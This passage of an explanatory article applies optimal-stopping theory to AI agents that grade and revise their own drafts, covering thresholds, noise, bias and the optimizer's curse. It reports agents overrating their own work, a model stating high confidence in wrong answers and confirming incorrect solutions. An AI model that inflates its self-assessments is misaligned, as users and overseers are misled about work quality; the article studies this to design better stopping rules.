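# When an AI agent should stop revising its work on the strength of its own noisy judgments

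## The revision loop and what it means to stop it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code runner. Many agents write a draft, grade it, and then either return it or revise it and grade the new version. Each revision takes time and money, and whether the agent revises again depends on a grade from a model that may be wrong about the work. When to stop is a question for optimal stopping, a branch of probability theory that began with Abraham Wald's work on statistical testing in the 1940s.

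### Draft, grade, decide, revise

Suppose a user asks an agent for a program that merges two customer lists and removes duplicates. The agent writes a first draft, compares it with the request, and grades it 6 out of 10, noting that the program treats "Smith" and "SMITH" as different people. Its stopping rule requires at least an 8, so it revises. The second draft ignores capitalization, and the agent grades it 8.5. The loop ends there, without establishing whether the program works on the user's real lists.

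*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described an early and influential version of this loop. A single language model, with no extra training, wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and revised it using that feedback, with all earlier drafts and comments in its prompt. The loop ended after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contained a stop signal, such as a high enough numerical score. It never ran past four rounds, and it returned the last draft.

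When three models revised code to make it run faster, their average score rose from 22.0 for the first draft to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three revisions, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from the first revision. The loop barely improved scores on school mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good, which left it nothing to revise in them. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five percentage points.

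Commercial agents now have the same loop built in, usually with a separate grader. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a system in which the user writes a rubric and a grader lists the criteria the draft fails. The grader works in its own context window, away from the choices the agent made along the way. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) use this system for a research brief. One agent writes the brief with citations, the grader opens every link and checks every quotation, and revision continues until the brief passes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that makes a model judge after each turn whether the user's completion condition holds, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises adding an explicit cap, such as five tries. In published research, the loop still most often stops after a fixed number of rounds. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large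 Language Models* (2025), *Self-Refine*'s loop can also end when output quality converges.

### True quality and the self-score

True quality is how good a draft really is by the standard that matters. For the merging program, that means removing every duplicate and nobody else. The agent does not see true quality. It has a self-score: the grade, confidence or pass/fail verdict that it gives its own draft. For a numerical grade,

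self-score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise is error that varies from draft to draft or from grading to grading and averages to zero. For example, a model that grades the same program five times may return 7, 8, 6, 8 and 7. Bias is error in one direction, usually upward. It may be constant, or it may grow with each revision if the revisions do more to raise the grade than to meet the user's needs. Averaging repeated gradings of a draft reduces the noise that varies between gradings, but not bias or a mistake that the model makes every time it reads that draft.

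An engineer at Anthropic who built a loop for designing web pages in 2026 found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a human observer would call it mediocre. The engineer found this upward bias worst in matters of taste, where no test can contradict the grade. These findings are one practitioner's reading of many runs, with no measured error rate.

A loop can end badly in two ways. Premature stopping means stopping when another revision would still have been worth the effort. Inflated stopping means stopping on a draft whose score overstates its true quality, because the agent stopped on the strength of that score. Suppose the second draft of the merging program deserved a 6 but the agent graded it too generously, at 8.5, and stopped. That stop is inflated, and if one quick revision would have fixed the remaining fault, it is also premature. Either problem can occur without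 the other. An agent that settles for an accurate 6 when it could easily have reached an 8 stops prematurely, but its score isn't inflated. An agent with nothing left to gain may stop at the right moment and still report too high a grade.

An agent that stops revising at the first high score will stop more often on scores that are too high than on scores that are too low, even if its grading errors average to zero over all drafts. The score it stops on will therefore tend to overstate the draft's quality.

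### Error rates for checks and revisions

Many checks give only a pass or a fail. The false acceptance rate, f, is the chance that a check passes a wrong draft. The false rejection rate, m, is the chance that it fails a correct draft. Discrimination, J = 1 − f − m, measures how well the check distinguishes correct drafts from wrong ones. A perfect check has J = 1. At J = 0, a wrong draft passes as often as a correct one, so the verdict gives no information about whether the draft is correct.

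The repair rate, r, is the chance that a revision turns a wrong draft into a correct one, and the damage rate, d, is the chance that it turns a correct draft into a wrong one. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses both rates, under other symbols, to separate checking errors from revision errors. Its model assumes that the rates are stable over a few rounds and that repeated checks of the same draft are independent. The paper presents both assumptions as approximations, since some drafts are harder to judge than others.

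The mathematics result in *Self-Refine* gives a rough lower bound on f, the share of wrong answers that the feedback approves. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the problems unaided, and its feedback approved 94% of its answers. Even if the feedback approved every correct answer, it must also have approved at least 19 of the roughly 25 wrong answers in every hundred, so f is about 0.76 or higher.

Now suppose that a share Q of all drafts is correct and the agent revises every draft. The correct share afterwards is Q(1 − d) + (1 − Q)r. With Q = 0.9, r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, it falls to 0.84. A revision is three times as likely to repair a wrong draft as to damage a correct one, but there are nine times as many correct drafts to damage.

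The agent can observe the pass rate, which on average equals f + JQ, but not Q itself. Wu and colleagues warn that the pass rate can rise while Q falls, either because J is low or because the error rates drift. Drift is the more serious problem. If f and m stay constant and J is positive, the average pass rate moves in the same direction as Q, and a low J only makes the movement hard to distinguish from chance variation. But if revision makes wrong drafts more persuasive, f could rise from 0.2 to 0.5 while m stays at 0.1. If Q fell from 0.80 to 0.75 at the same time, the average pass rate would rise from 76% to 80%.

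### The stopping problem

*Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations and a reward for stopping after each one. A stopping rule uses only what the decision-maker has seen so far to decide whether to stop or go on. In the revision loop the observations are the drafts and their scores. The reward is the true quality of the returned draft, less a cost c for each revision. If q is that quality and T is the number of revisions made before stopping, the agent needs the rule that maximises

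E[q − cT],

where E stands for the average over all the ways the drafts and scores might turn out.

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) formulates the loop this way for agents that write code. Quality and cost must be in the same unit, so the paper sets c to the average price of a round and multiplies the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, by a weight for how much quality is worth. A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If a perfect program is worth a dollar, such a round pays for itself only when it raises the expected score by more than 0.01.

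The theory still applies even though the agent never sees q. Ferguson's textbook shows that replacing an unseen reward with its expected value, given the observations so far, leaves the expected return of every stopping rule unchanged. The agent should therefore act on its best estimate of q, which differs from the self-score unless the score is exact.

When the loop has a maximum number of rounds, backward induction finds the best stopping rule. It starts from the last round, where the agent has to stop, and works back to the first. At each round it compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing and making the best choices from then on. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, finds the method in a lottery puzzle that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. With four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, a player draws one and may swap it for a random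 draw from the other three, but must keep the second ticket. A player holding the 1 can expect 3 pounds from a second draw, and a player holding the 2 can expect 2.67, so both should draw again. A player holding the 3 can expect only 2.33 and should keep it. A player who follows this rule wins 3.17 pounds on average, compared with 2.50 for a single draw.

For the revision loop, the same reasoning fits in one line, the Bellman equation:

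V(x, k) = max{ g(x), E[V(x′, k + 1)] − c }.

Here x is the state after k revisions, meaning everything the agent has seen that bears on the decision, and x′ is the state after one more revision. The function g(x) is the expected quality of the draft the agent would return now. V(x, k) is the value of acting optimally from that point, and in the last permitted round it equals g(x). The agent stops when the first term in the braces is at least as large as the second.

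Solving the equation requires a forecast of every later round. One-step look-ahead only compares stopping now with making exactly one more revision and then stopping, so the agent stops once g(x) is at least E[g(x′)] − c. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of Ferguson's textbook, shows that this rule can stop too early but never too late. If one more revision is worthwhile, the agent should continue, because at least one way of continuing beats stopping. But even if one more revision isn't worthwhile, two might be. With rewards of 1 now, 0 after one round and 2 after two rounds, one-step look-ahead stops at once and misses the reward of 2. Restructuring working code can follow this pattern, since the code often breaks before it gets better. In a problem with a last round, one-step look-ahead is optimal if, once it favours stopping, it continues to do so whatever happens next.

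### Three features that decide which theory applies

An agent that saves its drafts can return an earlier one, so the 37% rule from the secretary problem, a famous puzzle about when to stop searching, does not apply to it. In that problem, an interviewer sees a known number of applicants in random order, can rank each only against those already seen, and can never call back anyone rejected. Only hiring the very best applicant counts as success. When there are many applicants, the best rule is to pass over roughly the first 37% and then take the next one who is better than everyone so far. This succeeds about 37% of the time. An interviewer who could call people back, and paid nothing for interviews, would see everyone and then choose.

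Saving drafts takes almost no effort for an agent, so it can keep the highest-scoring draft so far and return it at the end, a policy called keep-best. Hammar and colleagues build this into their loop. The web-design engineer at Anthropic also had reason to want it, because he or she regularly preferred a middle draft to the last one. Keeping earlier drafts available also changes the mathematics of when to stop. In *Optimal Stopping*, Russo (2023) works through the sale of an asset before a deadline, with independent offers from the same distribution. If rejected offers lapse, the lowest offer the seller should accept depends on how much time remains, but if they stay open, one-step look-ahead is optimal throughout.

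Theories also differ on whether each revision builds on the last draft or starts afresh. Offers for an asset are fresh draws, so a poor offer today doesn't make tomorrow's worse. Proofreading is cumulative. In the textbook's version, each pass finds every remaining misprint with the same probability, so the expected catch shrinks from pass to pass, and the proofreader should stop when it no longer justifies the effort. Suppose a manuscript has 20 expected misprints, each pass finds half of those left, and a pass is worthwhile only if it is expected to catch more than two. The expected catches are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so the proofreader should make three passes. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for scattered rare errors, the proofreader can fix the number of passes in advance, because the number found so far doesn't help predict the number remaining.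 This is a reasonable argument for a fixed number of rounds when the proofreader knows these rates and never adds a misprint. A language model can damage its own draft by rewriting it, so Wu and colleagues treat rewriting separately from choosing among independent candidates.

Some loops mix refinement with fresh starts. Anthropic's design agent was told to refine its current direction if the scores were going well and otherwise to switch to a new one. On one museum website, it polished a conventional page for nine rounds, then discarded it in the tenth and built a three-dimensional gallery. A forecast based on the earlier rounds would not have predicted that change.

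The remaining feature is whether the score is exact. Hammar and colleagues run each draft against a test suite, score it by speed and memory use, and give zero to any draft that fails. Their theory treats this score as the draft's true quality, so under keep-best a bad revision wastes the resources spent on it but does no other harm. A bad revision can do more harm when the agent scores its own work, because the draft with the highest score may only be the one it graded most generously. A sensible estimate of that draft's quality is usually lower than its score and closer to the quality of an average draft. The state x then has to include the agent's belief about the quality of each saved draft, which depends on how far it can trust its own grades.

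### Five positions on when to stop

The simplest position is that the agent should stop as soon as its self-score reaches a set threshold. A second is that it should predict the effect of the next revision and stop when the expected gain, after allowing for possible damage, no longer justifies the effort. A third, drawn from sequential testing, is that it should repeat its checks and accept a draft only when the combined results provide enough evidence. A fourth is that it should track its own progress, stop when improvement ends, and return an earlier draft if that one was better. The fifth leaves the decision to an outside check, such as a test suite, a separate model or a person.

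## Stopping when the score reaches a set level

The agent in the customer-list example stops at 8 out of 10, regardless of how many drafts it has written or how fast they are improving. When an agent knows the quality of its drafts and keeps the best one, the solution to the Bellman equation is often a fixed threshold like this, even though the equation takes account of every later round.

### Searching among independent drafts

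Suppose an agent writes each draft from scratch, sees its exact quality, and may return any draft it has written. The best draft so far has quality m, and writing another reduces the agent's payoff by c. A new draft of quality X helps only if it beats m, so its expected gain is E[max(X − m, 0)]. This gain shrinks as m rises. The agent should keep writing until the gain no longer exceeds c.

*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook, works through this problem as the sale of a house, with offers in place of drafts. The threshold t is the quality at which the expected gain just covers the cost:

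E[max(X − t, 0)] = c.

Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A new draft exceeds t with probability 1 − t, and when it does, the average margin is (1 − t)/2. The condition becomes (1 − t)²/2 = c, so t = 1 − √(2c). If c = 0.02, then t = 0.8. One draft in five is that good, so the agent writes five on average. The draft it accepts lies between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9. Subtracting 0.02 for every draft, including the first, removes 0.1 on average and leaves a net value of 0.8.

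The net value equals the threshold because, at exactly 0.8, the agent is indifferent between keeping the draft and starting over. Starting over must therefore be worth 0.8 too.

Other rules do worse at the same cost per draft:

| Rule | Average number of drafts | Average quality returned | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Stop at 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Stop at 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
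| Stop at 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Stop at 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| Always write six drafts | 6 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Six drafts is the best fixed quota, but stopping at a threshold still does better. An agent with a quota of six keeps writing even if its first draft is excellent, and stops after the sixth even if all six are poor. The table also shows that a threshold set 0.1 too high does worse than one set 0.1 too low, because the number of drafts needed rises steeply near the top of the scale.

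If the agent can write unlimited drafts, it never goes back to an old one, because it would have stopped at any earlier draft that reached 0.8. The threshold would therefore be the same if the agent had to discard each draft before writing the next.

With a cap of ten drafts, however, about 11% of searches end without a draft that reaches 0.8. In those searches, an agent that kept its drafts returns the best of the ten, which averages 0.73, and 0.8 is still the right threshold for it to use throughout. An agent that can't go back to earlier drafts has to lower its threshold as the cap approaches. It should accept anything above 0.66 when three more drafts remain, above 0.60 when two remain, and above 0.48 when one remains.

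### A level that is good enough

Most developers who tell an agent to stop at 8 out of 10 choose that score without calculating it. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) described people who choose in this way. Someone selling a house, for example, might consider any price of $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. Simon called such a threshold an aspiration level, and later coined the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for searching until an option reaches it.

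A rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory, but the $25,000 offer has not arrived, and waiting for it costs money. Even a seller who cares about every dollar should therefore set a level and take the first offer that reaches it. The search equation gives that level. On a ten-point scale with evenly spread quality, the threshold should be 8 if an expected gain of 0.2 points is just enough to justify the effort of another draft, and 9 if 0.05 points is enough.

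A rough guess at the threshold can do nearly as well as the exact answer. In the table, an agent that stops at 0.7 loses only about 2% of the value it could have had. This is a practical argument for satisficing, since a developer can pick the number by hand without getting it quite right. Setting it far too high is worse, because an agent told to stop at 0.98 would write 50 drafts on average and spend more on them than the result is worth.

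Simon also suggested that aspiration levels adjust to experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. A fixed threshold of 8 out of 10 doesn't adjust, even though most first drafts deserve a 9 on some tasks and no draft will ever deserve more than a 7 on others.

### Why one threshold can serve every round of revision

When an agent revises, each new version starts from an old one, whereas each offer on a house is a fresh draw. The expected gain from another revision therefore depends on the current draft in a way that the house-selling problem leaves out. Hammar and colleagues extend the result to this case.

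In their model, x is the score of the best draft so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. A revision of that draft receives the score q(x) + w, where q(x) is the average score of revisions made from a draft at level x, and w is random variation around that average. The agent keeps whichever version is better, so the next state is

x′ = min{1, max{x, q(x) + w}}.

The reward for stopping is βx, where β is the value of a perfect draft, and each revision costs c.

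The result depends on two conditions on q. Monotonicity means that q(x) never falls as x rises, so better drafts lead to revisions that are at least as good on average. Diminishing returns means that q(x) − x, the expected gain from a revision, never rises as x rises. Independent drafts satisfy both conditions because their q is constant, so the house-selling problem is a special case.

The proof starts with the advantage of continuing over stopping, which is the expected rise in the score from the next revision, minus that revision's cost, plus the value of being able to revise again afterwards. Under the two conditions, a higher x shrinks both the expected rise and the value of later revisions. So if the agent should stop at some score, it should also stop at any higher score in the same round, which means each round has a threshold.

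These thresholds can only stay level or fall as the cap approaches. An agent with more rounds left can do at least as well as one with fewer, because it can ignore the extra rounds, so its threshold is at least as high.

The stopping thresholds stay the same from round to round because the agent keeps its best draft. Suppose its best score so far, x, is high enough that it would stop in the next round. If it revises once more now, its best score will still be at least x, so it will stop then. Continuing now therefore means making exactly one more revision. That revision is worth the same in either round, so if it isn't worth making in the next round, it isn't worth making now. Russo uses the same argument for an asset whose seller can return to old offers and loses interest on the money by waiting.

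One-step look-ahead is then all the agent needs. The common threshold is the lowest score x at which

β E[x′ − x] ≤ c.

With β = 1 and independent drafts spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives the earlier threshold of 1 − √(2c).

Without keep-best, the first two parts of the proof still hold, but the last does not. A bad revision could drop the agent's score below the threshold, and its best choice would then be to keep revising. Each round would still have a threshold, but the thresholds could fall from round to round, as they did for the agent that had to discard its drafts.

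*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that one-step look-ahead also fails for a seller who can't return to old offers. Under this rule, the seller compares the current offer with the average of the next one, less the cost of getting it. In the uniform example that is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, so the seller accepts anything above 0.48 and nets about 0.70, when 0.80 was possible. The calculation leaves out the option to reject a poor second offer and wait for a third.

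The proof also needs x to be the draft's real quality, which a noisy self-score is not.

This model also assumes that the best draft's score is the only information relevant to the next revision. A program that has failed its tests once and one that has failed them nine times both score 0, so the model predicts the same improvement for both. In practice, nine failures suggest that the task is hard or that the language model can't do it at all. If the program keeps failing, an agent with a single threshold above zero will keep revising it until it reaches the cap.

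### The test on EffiBench

Hammar and colleagues tested the rule on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks that tests whether a program works and how efficiently it runs. They used three inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. The scores came from running the programs, so they didn't depend on the models' judgments of their own work.

Each model first revised its programs for ten rounds on 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew by about the same amount each round. The researchers used these runs to estimate q for each model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve and estimates the uncertainty in it. All three curves satisfied monotonicity and diminishing returns. However, the proof treats the fitted curves as exact, and the paper leaves the effect of errors in them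 to future work.

Finding the best threshold took only seconds because it meant searching for a single number. Three optimization methods simulated the loop at different thresholds and reached similar results. As the theory predicts, the thresholds rose with the value placed on quality. At the lowest of the four values tested, a perfect program was worth one cent, roughly the price of one round with Haiku, so even a revision that turned a useless program into a perfect one would only break even. The other two models cost a half and a quarter as much per round, and their thresholds at low values were higher.

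The researchers then compared stopping rules on 50 tasks they had not used for fitting, with a cap of ten rounds and three runs of each method. The baselines were stopping after a fixed number of rounds, from one to six, and an adaptive rule from earlier work that chooses among thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The adaptive rule picks the threshold with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), an optimistic estimate of its performance based on the results so far.

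The optimized threshold had the highest average value (quality minus cost) in all twelve combinations of model and quality weight. No single fixed number of rounds was a good substitute, because the best number increased with the weight on quality. The UCB rule adjusted to the weight by itself, but its average value was still always lower than the optimized threshold's.

This is good evidence for a threshold when a developer has tests to run and past tasks to learn from. The comparison with the UCB rule is weaker evidence than the one with fixed rounds, because the optimized threshold was set using 500 earlier rounds per model on the same benchmark, while an adaptive rule has to use some of its attempts to find out which thresholds work. An agent facing an unfamiliar kind of task also has to find this out as it works.

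### When the agent doesn't know how good its drafts can get

The right threshold depends on the whole distribution of quality, especially on how often exceptional drafts occur. For example, average quality could stay at 0.5 and the deduction per draft at 0.02 while the distribution changes from uniform to exponential, so that most drafts are poor and a few are outstanding. The best threshold would then rise from 0.8 to 1.61, and the average search would lengthen from 5 drafts to 25. An agent that kept the old threshold would still accept about one draft in five, so nothing would seem wrong, but its average result after deductions would be 1.20 instead of 1.61.

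*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Pandora's Box to this problem. In this search puzzle, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s, a player faces closed boxes, each with a random prize and a fee for opening it, and may keep the best prize found. Weitzman gave each box a "fair-cap value", the prize in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals the fee. If the boxes are identical, the player stops once the best prize reaches this value. This is the same threshold as in the house-selling problem, and it equals 0.8 in the uniform example.

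Drafting answers with a language model is like opening identical boxes without knowing the distribution of their contents, so the agent has to learn that distribution from the drafts it writes. Kalayci and colleagues have the agent compute an upper confidence bound on the threshold, roughly the highest value that is plausible given the drafts so far. The agent stops when its best draft scores above that bound. After only a few drafts, the bound is high because rare excellent answers might still exist, so the agent keeps going. More drafts bring the bound down toward the true threshold. The method therefore tends to produce too many drafts rather than too few.

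For exponential rewards, the paper proves that as long as the bound holds, the agent's expected loss compared with a player who knows the distribution is at most about one average reward, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In the practical version, a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict human preferences, scores each answer. Typical scores vary widely from one prompt to the next, so no fixed score can serve as the threshold for all of them. The method instead estimates the 99th percentile of answer scores for each prompt and uses that as a benchmark. An answer that reaches the benchmark counts as fully acceptable. An answer one point below it gets an acceptance rate of 0.54, which comes from a standard formula for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to another.

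To find the benchmark, the agent first generates a minimum number of answers. It then fits a curve to the top half of their rewards and extrapolates to the rare high ones. Computing the threshold takes negligible time compared with writing an answer.

A user who can't say how much quality is worth can set a target acceptance rate instead. A target of 0.9, for example, means accepting an answer within about 0.2 reward points of the benchmark. This is satisficing with a level that adapts to the task, much as Simon proposed.

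The experiments covered 200 prompts, four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, and two reward models. For every combination, the researchers generated 960 answers and replayed them in 100 random orders. They compared the adaptive rule with best-of-N, the common practice of generating a fixed number of answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With the same average number of answers, the adaptive rule found the better answer more than 54% of the time at most cost levels, counting ties as half. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15–35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same rate, and the reduction was larger at higher targets.

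The adaptive rule achieved that saving even though the researchers chose the matching fixed number separately for each prompt, so Best-of-N already had the right number of answers for easy and hard questions. The rule needed fewer answers because it stopped when a good one happened to come early. The uniform example isolates this effect. An agent with a fixed quota needs nine drafts to reach an average quality of 0.9, whereas an agent that stops at a threshold needs five on average.

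These results are for independent answers, so they don't show how to learn the threshold when each draft builds on the last. They also treat the reward model's score as the thing to maximize, so an answer that scores highly would count as a success even if people disliked it.

### Stopping on the model's own confidence

Many agents have neither tests nor a reward model, so the developer asks the model how confident it is and stops the revisions once its stated confidence reaches a threshold. The rule has the same form as the one on EffiBench, but the score is the model's own opinion.

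Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, tried this with the model deepseek-v4-flash. The model answers a question, then repeatedly criticizes and revises its answer, up to a set limit. The loop can end early if the critique returns the single word CONFIRMED or if the model's stated confidence in its answer reaches a threshold.

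The researchers tried confidence thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 100 questions from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They hoped to find a level at which the model would accept its good answers and keep working on doubtful ones. At every threshold, the model stopped at its first draft on all 100 questions. In the 0.9 run, it was at least 90% confident in every answer, but 23 of them were wrong.

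The threshold passed every draft, wrong or correct, so f = 1, m = 0 and J = 0, and the check gave no information about which drafts were correct. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 81% across the four levels, but the loop never ran, so these differences are chance variation between sets of first drafts. The researchers did not test levels between 0.9 and 1, and a threshold such as 0.97 might have separated some good answers from bad ones. A developer would have to find such a level for each model, using questions with known answers.

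The failure did little harm on these questions because revision hardly helped there. With the confidence threshold switched off and up to three rounds allowed, accuracy was 76%, which is indistinguishable from the results without revision when there are only 100 questions. On harder questions, the same confidence would have ended the loop before revision could help. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the loop without a confidence threshold raised accuracy from 26.2% to 40.4%.

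CONFIRMED worked better than the numerical confidence. On 500 Big-Bench Hard questions, the first critique correctly confirmed 68% of all answers and wrongly confirmed 16%. It proposed changes to the rest, 10% that were wrong and 6% that were already correct. The model therefore judged its answers correctly 78% of the time. Yu and colleagues call this calibrated self-verification, but a critic that approved every answer would have been right 74% of the time.

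The same figures give the error rates. Wrong answers made up 26% of all answers, and the model confirmed 16% of all answers despite their being wrong, so f is about 0.62. Correct answers made up the other 74%, and the model challenged 6% of all answers despite their being correct, so m is about 0.08. Discrimination is therefore about 0.30. The verdict is somewhat informative, but a wrong answer is more likely to pass than to fail.

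Using the word saved money. The loop averaged between 2.1 and 2.4 model calls per question, usually one to write the answer and one to confirm it. The researchers estimated that it used 60% fewer tokens than a loop that always ran three rounds on Big-Bench Hard, 39% fewer on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 15% fewer on MATH. It was at least as accurate as the three-round loop on all three benchmarks, so a developer who would otherwise run a fixed number of rounds has reason to prefer it.

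CONFIRMED is a much weaker sign that the work is finished. On MATH, it ended the loop on 82% of the problems, but only 40.4% of the final answers were correct. Even if every correct answer had been confirmed, the model must have confirmed wrong answers on at least 41% of the problems, so more than half of its confirmations were mistaken. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a first-draft accuracy of 26% is surprisingly poor for a 2026 model, and the program that checked the answers may have rejected some correct ones over their formatting. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed the same pattern, stopping early on 78% of the problems and getting 43.2% right.

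## How noise and bias change a score threshold

The thresholds derived so far assume exact scores. An agent that has only a self-score must act on its best estimate of quality. How far that estimate is from the self-score depends on how noisy the grading is and how much the drafts differ in true quality.

### How far to trust a score

Suppose the agent writes each draft from scratch. True quality varies from draft to draft along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the noise in the grades follows another, and the two are independent. The best estimate of a draft's quality is then

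estimate = mean quality + k × (score − bias − mean quality),

where

k = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance).

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread. The weight k ranges from 0, when scores are pure noise, to 1, when they are exact.

Suppose drafts have a mean quality of 60 out of 100 with an SD of 10, and the grader has no bias and a noise SD of 10. One draft scores 80, which is 20 points above average. The draft may be good, or noise may have raised its score. Quality and noise vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the 20 points. The formula gives k = 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5 and an estimated quality of 70. With a noise SD of 5 the estimate would be 76, and with a noise SD of 20 it would be 64. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage.

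A k of about one half is realistic for some model graders. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two small older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions made up 55% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated gradings of the same answers made up the other 45%. That puts k at about 0.55, or lower if the models also consistently misjudged some answers.

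### Stopping on a lucky score

Suppose the agent now writes fresh drafts until one scores at least 80. Scores have an SD of √(100 + 100), or 14.1, so the threshold is 1.41 SDs above the mean of 60 and about one draft in 13 passes. On a normal curve, values above a cutoff of z SDs average φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) SDs above the mean, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of values below it. This ratio is 1.87 at z = 1.41, so the accepted draft scores 60 + 14.1 × 1.87, or about 86, on average.

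The accepted draft's score is 26 points above the mean, but half of that gap is noise, so its true score is about 73. Fewer than one in five accepted drafts have a true score of at least 80.

If the agent grades each draft four times and averages the results, the noise SD falls from 10 to 5 and k rises to 0.8. The accepted draft then scores about 84.5 and has a true quality of 79.6, so the inflation shrinks from 13 points to 5. The search takes longer because fewer mediocre drafts pass by luck, and only one draft in 27 now passes.

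That calculation assumes that the noise is new at every grading. Suppose instead that part of it, u, recurs each time the agent reads the draft, while the rest, v, is new each time. The average of n gradings then has a noise variance of

variance of u + (variance of v)/n.

More gradings shrink only the second term. If u and v each supply half of the original noise variance, the accepted draft is worth about 76 with four gradings, and further gradings cannot raise that above 77.

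| How the agent grades each draft | k | Drafts that pass | Average accepted score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.50 | 7.9% | 86.4 | 73.2 |
| Four times, all noise new each time | 0.80 | 3.7% | 84.5 | 79.6 |
| Four times, half the noise variance recurring | 0.62 | 5.8% | 85.5 | 75.7 |
| Endlessly, half the noise variance recurring | 0.67 | 5.1% | 85.1 | 76.8 |
| Exactly | 1.00 | 2.3% | 83.7 | 83.7 |

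Recurring error can make up more than half of the total error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models to judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. N verdicts with correlation ρ carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten verdicts therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. By the same formula, no number of verdicts could carry more information than 1/ρ independent ones, which is two at the lowest correlation.

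In simulations by Zhang and Martinez, the majority verdict of ten independent gradings was right 99.6% of the time. When the gradings were strongly correlated (ρ = 0.9), the majority was right 86.5% of the time, the same as a single grading. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model's gradings might be less correlated, although the correlation showed no apparent relation to model size within that range.

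Using different models as graders helps only somewhat, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

### The optimizer's curse

Inflated stopping is a case of a more general result. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This applies to an agent that writes a fixed number of drafts and returns the one with the highest score.

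Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that when scores are unbiased, the highest-scoring draft's score is on average at least as high as its true quality. Let A be the draft with the highest score and B the draft with the highest true quality, which may be the same draft. B's quality is at least as high as A's, so A's score minus A's quality is at least A's score minus B's quality. A's score is at least as high as B's, so that second difference is at least B's score minus B's quality. This last difference averages zero because the scores are unbiased, so A's score minus A's quality averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

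The curse is worst when the options are equally good, since the choice then depends on noise alone. Ben-Haim reproduces examples from the original paper in which the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations (SDs) of the noise with three equal options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. An agent with a noise SD of 10 points that returns the best-scoring of ten equally good drafts will overstate its quality by about 15 points.

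Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, but less than the original paper reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the average disappointment for three options with true values one noise SD apart from 0.22 to 0.54 SDs. In that case, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of its choice on average.

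Errors that all the options share also weaken the curse. If the agent overrates every draft by the same amount, no draft gains an advantage over the others. The final score still contains this bias, but selection doesn't make it larger.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, in which the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge and chooses by the result. In the normal model, this is the formula with k. Accepted drafts score 86.4 on average, which the formula shrinks to 73.2, their average true quality. The correction works for any stopping rule based only on the scores, because the estimate already uses all the information the scores contain about quality, and the decision to stop adds none.

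If every draft has the same k, shrinkage keeps the drafts in the same order and lowers only the estimates of the better ones. The order can change when the agent has examined some drafts more closely than others. Suppose one draft scored 84 on a single grading and another averaged 81 over four independent gradings. The first draft's estimate is 72 and the second's is 76.8, so the agent should return the second draft despite its lower score.

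### How noise moves the best threshold

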